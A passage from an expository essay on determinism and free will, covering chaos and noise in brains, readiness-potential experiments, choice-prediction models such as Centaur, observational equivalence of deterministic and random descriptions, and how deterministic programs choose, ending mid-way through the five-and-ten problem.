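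The clearest case of chaos that AI Impacts reports is the epileptic seizure, in which brain activity becomes simpler and the uncertainty about it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The uncertainty can double much faster in small groups of cells. In the inferior olive of guinea pigs, a structure that helps to time movements, it doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. These cases don't show that a healthy human brain is chaotic as a whole, and *Harnessing and modulating chaos to sample from neural generative models* (2024) still calls it "empirically unclear" when and to what extent brains are chaotic.

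### Could quantum events reach behaviour?

In 1996 Robert Kane proposed that chaos in the brain might amplify quantum events when a person is torn between options. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked and must choose between stopping to help and going on. The conflict creates chaos in her neural networks, which makes them sensitive to undetermined quantum events. Whether her effort to help or her effort to go on succeeds is undetermined until she decides.

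Chaos could do this quickly enough. Forty doublings multiply a difference by about a trillion, and at the speed of the guinea pigs' inferior olive they would take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. But this assumes that differences grow at the same rate all the way from molecules to whole networks, and no experiment has followed this growth that far.

Physicists often also object that quantum effects vanish too fast in a warm brain. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of two alternatives that still affect each other, but contact with the surroundings destroys it in a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that if a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, with about a million sodium ions on both sides of its membrane at once, collisions with nearby particles would end the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. He got about 10⁻¹³ seconds for signals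 in microtubules, the protein tubes in cells where Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff had proposed that quantum computation occurs. Neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to do anything, which is at least ten billion times longer than either estimate. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated the microtubule figure in 2002 and got up to a ten-thousandth of a second, which is still shorter than a spike.

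Tegmark's figures are strong evidence that the brain does not compute with long-lived superpositions. They do not affect Kane's proposal, which needs only single events with undetermined results. Decoherence stops the possible outcomes from affecting each other, but on the standard view, which one occurs is still a matter of chance. For example, the detector in the decay switch from the first section loses any superposition almost at once, yet nobody can predict when it will click.

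A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, although AI Impacts reports that the retina does not seem to signal the brain until it has detected close to ten. Suppose a flash is so faint that a person's rods absorb ten photons on average, and she sees it whenever they absorb at least ten. She will then see it about 54 per cent of the time. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determines how many photons her rods absorb, so if she has agreed to press a button when she sees a flash, a quantum event determines whether she presses it.

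Quantum events can therefore change behaviour, but this example adds no freedom, because the chance lies in what reaches the eye. No experiment has traced a decision to quantum events inside the brain. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that molecules there amplify quantum effects, though some molecules appear to do so in the eyes of birds that navigate by the earth's magnetic field. Kane's mechanism would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary thermal noise. If chaos amplified the deterministic jostling of molecules rather than quantum events, the businesswoman's decision would be just as hard to predict, and the recordings would look the same. Even if the mechanism exists, it is still open to the luck objection.

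### A middle scale without chaos

Whether microscopic noise affects behaviour depends on every scale in between. Heninger and Johnson argue that a single middle scale without chaos would be enough to average the noise out. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels, each open half the time. The number open will usually be within about 50 of 5,000, an error of 1 per cent. If the cell's response is not chaotic, the error stays around 1 per cent, and a model of the cell can ignore individual channels.

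But averaging alone would not protect the brain completely. The remaining 1 per cent needs only seven doublings to become as large as the signal, and chaos at a larger scale could still amplify it that much. A computer avoids this problem because its circuits restore every voltage to the nearer of two levels, which removes small errors. Neurons do this only partly. A spike has nearly the same height every time, but it can still come slightly early or late, and in the simulation by Nolte and colleagues, slight shifts in timing were enough to make the whole network diverge.

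Heninger and Johnson conclude that no scale of the brain is inherently free of chaos, and that in some parts of the brain, some of the time, an unbroken chain probably leads from atoms to behaviour. They admit that this is hard to show. Their evidence comes from squid, lobsters, guinea pigs and rabbits under different conditions, so it suggests that chaos is possible at each scale, but not that it occurs at every scale of one brain at once.

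AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that, where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. If that is right, nobody could predict a person's behaviour in detail by copying their brain. The exact time depends on the copy's accuracy. If errors double every half second, a copy accurate to one part in a million would match for about ten seconds. The two brains would then differ in which neurons fire and when, but both people might still stop at a red light. According to the same page, some human behaviour is clearly predictable, and the statistics of a chaotic process can be predictable even when its details are not.

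### Predicting a brain and controlling it

A system that nobody can predict may still be controllable. Under the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*), discussed earlier, a value of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75, but any small error doubles at each step. A controller who can measure *x* to within 0.0001 and nudge it after every step can hold it near 0.75 indefinitely. Each time, she moves it back to within 0.0001 of 0.75, and the error grows to no more than about 0.0002 before she corrects it again. If she stopped, she could not predict the value of *x* beyond about thirteen steps.

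Heninger and Johnson say that control of this kind requires the controller to act faster than the Lyapunov time, before errors grow too large, and to use signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. If a brain mainly amplifies differences in what the person sees and hears, someone who controls those sights and sounds could in principle steer it. If it amplifies the motion of its own molecules, the controller would have to make atomic-scale corrections inside the brain many times a second. They think such a brain would be impossible to predict or to control completely.

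This applies only to control over the details. A scientist consulted by The Transmitter pointed out that changing the rule a chaotic system follows can be easier than repeatedly correcting its state. If the 4 in the rule becomes 2.8, almost every starting value ends up at 0.64 without further corrections. The scientist suggested that some of the brain's chemicals work like this, making whole regions more or less active without specifying each spike.

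Chaos increases the influence of small events, since one spike can alter the whole later pattern of firing. It also makes that influence hard to use, because an agent who cannot foresee the effects of an action cannot choose it to get the result she wants. To act effectively, a brain needs small events to matter in some places and cancel out in others.

### What noise and chaos might be for

AI Impacts suggests that if chaos had no use in brains, evolution would have removed much of it. This argument is weak by itself, because chaos appears in almost any large network with strong connections and may just be a side effect of those connections. Researchers have proposed specific uses, and the simplest involves noise rather than chaos.

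Suppose a neuron fires when its input passes 1, and a faint signal raises the input from 0 to 0.8. Without noise the cell never fires, so the signal has no influence on its firing. The table shows the effect of adding noise with a bell-shaped distribution to the input.

| Typical size of noise | P(spike \| do(signal on)) | P(spike \| do(signal off)) | Influence of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
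| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

A moderate amount of noise lets the signal cross the threshold, and a large amount swamps it. Biologists call this stochastic resonance and have shown that it affects human balance and the behaviour of paddlefish, which sense electric fields. It is an exception to the rule that noise between a cause and its effect reduces influence. But the noise helps only because the threshold is too high for the signal. If the threshold were 0.4, the signal would have an influence of 1 without noise. Pseudo-random noise would work as well as random noise.

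A more elaborate proposal is that a network could represent uncertainty by sampling. Suppose a person hears and glimpses an animal in the dark. Sight alone gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that it is to the north, north-east or east, and hearing alone gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the directions were equally likely beforehand and the two senses err independently, she should multiply the two probabilities for each direction and rescale the products to add up to 1, which gives about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.03. A network that samples would represent one direction at a time, spending about 49 per cent of the time on north, 49 per cent on north-east and the rest on east.

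A sampler needs a source of variation to keep it moving between options. *Neural Dynamics as Sampling* (Buesing, Bill and colleagues, 2011) used randomly firing neurons. Yu Terada and Taro Toyoizumi showed in 2024 that chaos can provide the variation instead. According to a summary from their institute, RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), they gave a chaotic network sensory information about an object's position. Which neuron fired changed irregularly from moment to moment, but over time the share of firing for each direction came close to the best possible estimate of its probability.

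A chaotic process can produce reliable frequencies because its long-run averages are stable even when its individual steps are unpredictable. Repeatedly applying the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) gives values below 0.25 a third of the time in the long run, from almost any starting value between 0 and 1. *Where's the Noise?* makes a similar case with a fully deterministic network that learns from its inputs. The network's activity varies from trial to trial much as activity in the cortex does, and it shows some of the features that sampling theories predict.

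To find out whether real brains sample by chaos or by molecular noise, an experimenter would ideally restart the same brain from the same state, as Nolte and colleagues did with their model. That is impossible in an animal, so experimenters instead watch how a small disturbance spreads. Toyoizumi said in 2024 that the meaning of those experiments was still debated. A year later, Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed in mice that a few extra spikes spread widely, but they explained this by a network poised between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself. In their simulations of such a network, each unit passes activity to its neighbours by chance.

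## How far behaviour is determined: experiments since 1983

Since nobody can restart a living brain from the same state, experimenters have taken a measurement and tested how well it predicts what a person or animal does next. A good prediction shows that the measurement carries information about the act, but not that the act was certain, and a poor one may only mean that the experimenters measured too little.

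### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in the EEG over the brain's motor areas that shows up when researchers average many recordings. It begins a second or more before people move of their own accord. Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked in 1983 whether it also begins before people decide to move. Their participants watched a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge. When they had not planned ahead, the potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement on average and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it, so the potential preceded the urge by about 350 milliseconds.

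Libet concluded that the brain starts such acts unconsciously, although he thought people could still veto them at the last moment. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for signs that holding back has earlier causes too. When a cue appeared, participants chose either to press a key at once or to wait briefly. EEG activity just before the cue predicted their choice.

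These results show when people become aware of a decision, but they provide little evidence about determinism, because the unconscious activity that comes first could be a matter of chance. *The performance of mind* also points out that Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move before the potential began, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

Libet's average is also a poor guide to any one movement. He looked only at the seconds before people moved, so he never counted the times when the voltage drifted and no movement followed. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, the voltage becomes more negative before only about two-thirds of individual movements and more positive before the rest.

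### Predicting single choices

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues tried to predict individual choices using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Fourteen people lay in the scanner and pressed a left or a right button whenever they liked. A computer program used activity patterns near the front of the brain, about seven seconds before people reported deciding, to identify the button. It was correct about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because blood oxygen responds a few seconds late, the team estimated that the predictive brain activity occurred up to ten seconds before the reported decision.

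Ten seconds is a long time, but 60 per cent accuracy amounts to very little information. By the same formula as for the noisy intention earlier, it gives

1 − [−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4] = 0.03 bit,

out of the one bit needed to know which button a person will press. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could do about as well in tasks like this by looking only at a person's previous presses. People who try to choose spontaneously still fall into patterns, and the scanner may have detected traces of them.

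In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues got higher accuracy by recording from single neurons. They recorded 1,019 neurons in twelve people with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, as they performed a version of Libet's task. Many neurons gradually fired faster or slower over the last second and a half before the reported urge. A program used 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, to tell whether a short piece of recording came from early or late in the run-up to a movement. It was more than 80 per cent accurate 700 milliseconds before the urge. Every run-up ended in a movement, so the result does not show how often the same firing occurs when people stay still.

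### A signal that wanders across a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the gradual build-up comes largely from the way researchers average their data. In their model, activity *x* in the motor system changes in each short time step Δ*t* by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

The term *I* is a constant push towards moving, which arises because participants know that they are supposed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains activity faster when there is more of it. *ξ* is a new random number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold *β*. Schurger and colleagues measured time in seconds and fixed *c* at 0.1. They found that *k* = 0.5, *I* = 0.11 and *β* = 0.298 best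 matched how long their participants waited.

Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k* = 0.22 and the person would never move. Noise makes *x* vary around 0.22 with a typical deviation of 0.1, so it eventually reaches 0.298, at a time determined by the noise.

This wandering is slow, because the leak takes about 1.4 seconds to remove half of any excess. If *x* is high now, it was probably fairly high a second ago. Suppose someone collects many moments when *x* stood at 0.298 and averages what came before them. Once the signal has settled into its wandering, the average at *τ* seconds earlier is

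0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5*τ*).

This gives an average of 0.231 four seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. The average rises smoothly even though *x* moved up and down in every run. The model counts only the first time *x* crosses the threshold, which makes the ramp steeper by excluding runs in which *x* was above the threshold earlier. A share price that moves at random shows a similar climb, on average, before each record high. If the researchers had started from moments picked without regard to *x*, the average would have been flat.

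To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people repeat Libet's task. The parameters fitted to the waiting times also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 people who had a measurable one. They then added a click at unpredictable moments, which told participants to press immediately. If the signal fluctuates all the time, some clicks should come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants could not have been preparing for the clicks, because they could not predict them. The fast responses were also spread evenly over each trial, so a growing readiness to move did not explain them.

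On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the button press, close to when people report the urge, so Libet's gap mostly disappears. The model might also explain why neural activity in crayfish builds up for one to two seconds before they start to walk, since slow fluctuations in neural activity seem to be common among animals. Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential *could* reflect such fluctuations. More recent work, including *Probing for intentions*, describes the potential's meaning as still contested.

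Participants' timing also had some pattern. A long wait tended to follow another long wait, and people slightly preferred to press when the dot was in the lower half of the clock. The model leaves out both patterns.

### The same ramp without noise

The noise in this equation does not have to be physically random. Schurger and colleagues ran their simulations in MATLAB, a program that normally uses pseudo-random numbers, so a deterministic process can generate the ramp and the spread of waiting times.

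Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that the evidence for a role of random fluctuations is so far only indirect. They report that a model in which the build-up itself is deterministic can explain the data in a similar way. It is easy to see how this could work. Remove the noise from the equation, and let the push *I* vary slightly from one trial to the next. The signal then reaches the threshold after

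−(1/*k*) ln(1 − *kβ*/*I*) seconds.

A push of 0.16 gives a wait of 5.4 seconds, and a push of 0.15 gives one of 10 seconds, so small differences in a person's attention or boredom could produce very different waits. Averaging backwards would again show a ramp, this time because the signal really climbs on every trial.

Bogler and colleagues also calculate that even in the original model, the constant push adds more to the signal than the noise does. More than half of the simulated movements happen in the first five seconds, while the push is still raising *x* towards its settled level. Without the push, the simulated movements would come far later than people's do. So it is misleading to say that noise alone starts a movement in the model.

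Some evidence also suggests orderly preparation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waited for a target on a screen. In one condition they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in another they skipped when instructed. Brain recordings from different trials became more alike as a skip approached, and more so when people chose the moment themselves. The accumulator model could reproduce this effect only with the extra assumption that its noise shrinks before a self-initiated act.

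### Choices with consequences

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared choices almost nobody cares about, such as which finger to move or when, with choices about money. Eighteen people rated a set of charities and then saw them in pairs. In some blocks, the charity they picked would get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The pictures and finger movements were the same in both kinds of block. "Easy" pairs contained charities with very different ratings, and "hard" pairs contained charities with similar ones.

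| Choice | Agreed with earlier ratings | Average response time | Clear readiness potential | Difference the key made to a charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, easy | 99% | 2.1 seconds | No | $1,000 |
| Real, hard | 83% | 2.5 seconds | No | $1,000 |
| Arbitrary, easy | 54% | 1.0 second | Yes | $0 |
| Arbitrary, hard | 49% | 1.0 second | Yes | $0 |

The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not, on average, before real ones. The evidence for its absence is moderate, since in the best-controlled comparison the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential before real choices as if there was one. Five of the 18 people did show a significant downward drift before real choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Slower responses in the real choices did not seem to account for the difference, which remained when the team compared fast real choices with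 slow arbitrary ones.

Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model to cover both real and arbitrary choices. Each option has its own signal, and the first signal to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines the choice. In easy real choices, the fitted pushes would raise the preferred charity's signal to 0.44 without noise, and the other's to only 0.12, so the person's values nearly always determine the result. In easy arbitrary choices, the two signals would level off at 0.45 and 0.40 without noise. Both would cross the threshold at nearly the same time, so noise has a large effect on which crosses first.

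The last column of the table is relevant to whether an influential act has to be unpredictable. Anyone who had seen a participant's ratings could predict her easy real choices almost perfectly, and each of those choices redirected $1,000. Her arbitrary choices were almost as unpredictable as coin tosses and had no effect on the donations. Libet's experiment, which philosophers have cited for decades in debates about free will, studied choices much more like the arbitrary ones.

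### Flies, finches and rats

Some animals seem to produce variable behaviour even when nothing around them changes. In 2007 Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues attached fruit flies to a device that measured their attempts to turn, and surrounded them with a plain white drum. The flies made clusters of quick turns with long pauses between them. If their brains only responded to their surroundings, with some noise added, the turns should have been scattered randomly over time, like radioactive decays.

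The team then tried to forecast each fly's turning from its earlier turns. One method fitted a single rule to the whole recording, and another gave more weight to past moments that resembled the present one. The second did better, which suggests a nonlinear process rather than filtered noise. Maye and colleagues concluded that flies have a brain mechanism that generates spontaneous turns. Their analysis could not show whether that mechanism magnifies physical randomness or small deterministic differences inside the fly.

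Songbirds use variation to learn. A young zebra finch babbles at first and gradually learns to copy an adult's song. In 2005 Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee temporarily silenced a brain area called LMAN in young finches, and their songs immediately became much more uniform. LMAN therefore actively adds variation to the song. Two years later, Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard showed that adult Bengalese finches can learn from the variation that remains in their songs. When, for example, they played a burst of noise over a particular syllable whenever its pitch was too low, the birds gradually raised the pitch and avoided most of the bursts. The birds could learn this only because the pitch had varied a little from one song to the next. This is close to William James's picture, in which variation comes first and selection follows.

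Rats can make their choices less predictable when that helps them. In a 2014 experiment by Gowan Tervo, Alla Karpova and colleagues, a rat chose left or right and got a reward only if a computer opponent had failed to predict its choice. Against weaker programs, rats learned the opponent's patterns and outguessed it. When they could not outguess a stronger program, they began choosing almost without regard to their past choices and rewards, much as a mixed strategy requires. An observer could therefore predict fairly well when a rat's choices would become unpredictable. The researchers could also switch rats between the two modes by changing the signals that reach the anterior cingulate cortex from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells that releases noradrenaline.

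### Noise or the wrong rule

People often choose an option that looks worse, given what they have learned. Psychologists study this with games in which two options pay different amounts and the payoffs drift over time. A player who always picks the option with the higher estimated value is called "greedy". Real players often pick the other option, and many researchers assumed that they were exploring to find out whether it had improved.

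Charles Findling, Valentin Wyart and colleagues proposed in 2019 that most of these choices come from noise in learning. In their model, a player updates the estimated value of an option by

new value = old value + *α*(reward − old value) + noise,

where *α* is the speed of learning and the noise is larger after bigger surprises. Noise of this kind leaves a different trace in the data from noise that enters only when the player chooses. A slip at the moment of choice is over once the choice is made, but an error in learning carries over, because the next update starts from the wrong value. Findling and colleagues attributed the majority of non-greedy choices to learning noise. Its size from trial to trial also went along with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and with widening of the pupils.

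Jeffrey Beck, Alexandre Pouget and colleagues had given a reason in 2012 to distrust such conclusions. They argued that much of what looks like noise in people's judgements could come from deterministic but mistaken reasoning. Take a person who estimates a distance by combining two cues. One cue has an error variance of 1 and the other has an error variance of 9, and the errors are independent. The best method gives the first cue a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, so the variance of the estimate is

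0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9.

If she gives both cues a weight of 0.5, the variance rises to

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5.

Nothing in her head is random, and she would give the same answer every time to the same pair of cues. But a researcher who assumed that she used the best weights would attribute the extra 1.6 to internal noise.

Repeating a problem exactly can help to separate the two explanations, since a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same evidence even if the rule is bad. In 2016 Jan Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues studied how people combine a series of ambiguous pictures into one judgement. They concluded that about two-thirds of the loss from imperfect reasoning came from imprecision and the rest from systematic mistakes. Noise therefore seems to cause most of this loss in that task. Beck's point still partly applies, because some of the measured imprecision may be deterministic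 if people's rule also depends on how tired they are or what they saw a minute ago.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Centaur, a model published by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues in 2025, is the broadest attempt so far to predict individual choices. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Given the instructions and what a participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next response.

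Centaur predicted the responses of people whose records it had not seen better than psychologists' specialised models did, in all but one of the experiments that the team compared. Its average score, based on the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent. The specialised models scored 0.56, or about 57 per cent. These averages mix experiments with different numbers of options, so it makes little sense to compare them with the 50 per cent of a coin toss. They probably also understate how predictable everyday choices are, because psychologists tend to study close decisions rather than obvious ones, such as whether people prefer $10 to $5.

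Critics have mainly disputed the claim that Centaur models human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with a command to always give the same answer. Centaur did worse without the original instructions, but it still often predicted the recorded human choices better than specialised models did. A person who followed the new command would have made quite different choices. Centaur seems to rely heavily on patterns in the order of people's responses, as Lages and Jaworska's program did. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but it matters much less for measuring how predictable people are, because those patterns are part of their behaviour.

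### A deterministic coin

Better data might raise these figures, but there is a more basic obstacle to learning whether behaviour is determined by observing it. Suppes (1993), in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, argued that no possible observations could settle the choice between determinism and indeterminism. The billiard table described earlier was one of his examples. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, uses a simpler one called the baker's system, named after the way a baker works dough.

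A point sits in a square with sides of length 1. At each step, the system stretches the square to twice its width, flattens it to half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. The point moves with it. The rule is deterministic and can be run backwards.

An observer who sees only whether the point is in the left half (0) or the right half (1) records one digit per step. These are the digits of the point's starting horizontal position, written as a binary fraction. The first digit gives the half the point is in, and each step deletes that digit and shifts the others one place to the left. If the point starts at 0.1011, for example, the record begins 1, 0, 1, 1. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the rest, so a record of any length has the same statistics as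 tosses of a fair coin.

The problem remains with a better camera. Suppose the camera divides the square into 1,024 columns and 1,024 rows, which reveals the first ten binary digits of the point's horizontal and vertical positions. The observer can then narrow the point's next position to two small squares, each with probability one half, because one digit of that position is still unknown. The motion therefore looks like a random process with two possible moves at every step. Doubling the number of columns would reveal the missing digit, but the next digit would still be hidden.

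Werndl proves that for a class of chaotic systems, some random process of this kind matches the deterministic one to any finite accuracy. She also proves that plain coin tosses cannot match such a system at every accuracy, because close observation shows that the next position depends on the present one. Her *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) finds no general difference in the probabilities that would distinguish the two kinds of description in continuous time.

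Suppes gives an example from astronomy. Two equal masses orbit each other, and a third, very light body moves up and down along a line through the centre of their orbit. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that the times between its crossings of the orbital plane, counted in whole units, can form any sequence of numbers above a certain size, given the right starting conditions. If one number stands for heads and another for tails, every possible series of coin tosses matches the motion of some body that obeys Newton's laws. The same is true of the text of every book in the Library of Congress if each letter has its own number.

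### From planets to people

Suppes (1994), in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, applied this argument to human action. The same muscle force does not always produce the same movement, so the nervous system has to keep correcting an arm or a leg as it moves toward a target. Suppes thought that no data could show whether the underlying process was unstable and deterministic or involved real chance. But knowing the goal makes some predictions easy. If a man goes to the nearest grocery store for milk, his wife can predict where he will end up to within a metre or so, even though nobody can calculate his exact path from physics.

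Suppes took this ability to pursue a goal and correct mistakes as evidence of free will, whichever description of the world is right. He was willing to grant a weak form of it even to a thermostat. Oddly, he defines a voluntary movement partly as one that physics fails to predict, so progress in physics could make a movement involuntary without any change in the person. His point about goals and correction does not depend on that condition.

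Suppes's mathematical argument also has limits. Mathematicians have proved the theorems only for particular systems, not for a brain, though Suppes conjectured that they hold for most physical processes above a certain complexity. Evidence other than behaviour could also favour one description. If physicists had a well-tested deterministic theory of the molecules at synapses, it would be reasonable to prefer a deterministic account of the brain, even if a random one fitted people's behaviour equally well. Suppes's argument does rule out choosing between the two descriptions from a record of behaviour alone, for systems the theorems cover.

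The claim that human behaviour is deterministic can still be empirical if it specifies what is held fixed, what follows from it, and how reliably. No single figure for reliability covers all behaviour. When Maoz and colleagues had people choose between two charities they had rated very differently, the participants picked the one they had rated higher 99 times in 100. A program that uses a brain scan to predict which button a person will press is right only 60 per cent of the time.

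Repeated choices can show how much a predictor could improve. Suppose a person faces the same problem many times and picks the same option 90 per cent of the time, with no apparent pattern to the exceptions. Any two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. Nobody who knows only the problem can predict her answers with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the long run. If researchers then find that most of the exceptions came late in the evening, they can improve their predictions by including the time of day. The remaining errors may come from causes they haven't measured or from real chance, and they can't tell which from her answers alone.

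## How a deterministic program can choose: work in decision theory since 2006

A record of what someone chose can't show whether earlier events had already fixed the choice. Programs are easier to study because anyone with the code can follow every step from input to output. Some programs compare several actions before they output one, even though they use no random numbers. Decision theorists have tried to explain what it means for such a program to evaluate an action it will never take.

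### Choice machines

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, argued in his 2006 book *Good and Real* that people are machines that make choices, even if the universe is deterministic. In a later talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he described a simulated world whose program fixes everything that happens in it. A creature there has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went right and would fall if it went left, so it goes right. Drescher said that choosing consists of this computation, which selects an action according to how desirable its result would be. The computation's outcome was fixed in advance, but so is the total when a computer adds a list of numbers, and the computer still does the addition.

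He answered fatalists much as Chrysippus had. A creature that compares its options will get more fruit than one that does nothing because it can't change the future, or one that moves at random.

Drescher also made the more contentious claim that he has a choice about some facts of the distant past, though he can't change or cause them. Suppose he wants the universe to have been, a billion years ago, in a state that leads by deterministic laws to his right hand being up now. If he raises his hand, the universe was in such a state. He claimed as much choice about this fact as about raising his hand. If he is right, the consequence argument fails because its premise that nobody has a choice about the distant past is false. He admitted that a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be the case if" means, which he did not have.

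John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already written a choice process down in logic. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides it into two parts. The first works out the result of each available action without saying which action will occur, so it describes a branching future. The second is a fixed rule:

Choose(*a*, *b*) = *a* if the agent prefers Result(*a*) to Result(*b*), and otherwise *b*.

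If one action would leave greedy John with $2 million and the other with $1 million, the rule implies that he takes the first. The whole process is deterministic, although its first part is a theory in which either action might happen.

On McCarthy's definition, a system has this simple free will only if it compares results. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead has it, but one that looks up each position in a stored table does not, even if it plays exactly the same moves. McCarthy doubted that animals compare results, and proposed a test for apes. An ape moves a lever that sends a prize bouncing past six baffles, either to itself or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape trained on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting where the prize would go.

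### "Could" as reachability

Yudkowsky expected the objection that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything else. *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) answers it by explaining "could" in terms of a simple planning program. The program keeps a list of states it has found a way to reach. It starts with the present state, adds the states that each available action would lead to, and repeats this from each new state until the list includes the goal. If a driver in San Jose knows how to get to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, then Berkeley is reachable even if she never makes the trip.

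A planner has to label its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky proposed that "I could do that" is how the label "reachable" feels to someone whose brain runs such a search. A man might truthfully say that he could jump off a cliff even though his brain is built so that he never will, because "could" refers to the options in his search, not to the one it selects. Yudkowsky distinguished this "could" from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which expresses a probability rather than an ability to have one at will.

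This account explains how planning works better than it explains how freedom feels. According to *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, a survey of the debate, the philosopher Terence Horgan thinks we experience our movements as coming from ourselves rather than from our mental states. That experience can be read as compatible or incompatible with determinism.

Reachability also doesn't determine who is free in the sense that matters for blame. The woman whose hypnotist has made her unable to want a walk can still list walking among her options, so on this account she could go. Reachability does explain how a deterministic system can have several options to compare.

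### A program with two options

Drescher's creature could be a four-line program. Suppose that in its world, going left yields a reward of −100 and going right yields 10.

1. Set *L* to the payoff for going left.
2. Set *R* to the payoff for going right.
3. If *R* is greater than *L*, go right.
4. Otherwise, go left.

Line 1 sets *L* to −100, so the program has evaluated an action it will not take. Line 2 sets *R* to 10. Line 3 sends the creature right because 10 is greater than −100, so line 4 never runs.

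| Statement about going left | True? | What makes it true or false |
|---|---|---|
| The creature goes left | No | The code and the payoffs |
| Going left would pay −100 | Yes | The world's rule, which covers both moves |
| Left is one of its options | Yes | Line 1, which evaluates it |
| It would go left if the payoffs were swapped | Yes | Line 4, which would then run |
| It could go left with the same code and payoffs | No | The code, which allows only one result |

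The last two rows test whether the creature can "do otherwise". It passes on the looser reading, in the first of these rows, and fails on the strict one. Its influence over whether it gets the fruit is still 1, because getting the fruit depends on its move.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 matter because the comparison makes the creature's move depend on what lies on each side. This dependence is the difference between influence and control described earlier. A program consisting only of "go right" would make the same move here, but it would still go right if the fruit and the cliff were swapped. A creature that tossed a coin to choose its move would average −45.

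### The five-and-ten problem

The four-line program takes the world's rule as given and never reasons about its own code. A more capable program might also deduce what it will do. It would then have to evaluate the consequences of an action that it can prove it won't take, and ordinary logic gives a useless answer. In logic, "if *A*, then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. So if the creature doesn't go left, "if it goes left, it gets −100" and "if it goes left, it gets a million" are both true.

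Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study the theory of AI agents, show how this can go wrong in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which gives the agent whichever note it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

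Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five, even though its procedure looks safe. The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent's search will then find the proof.
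2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
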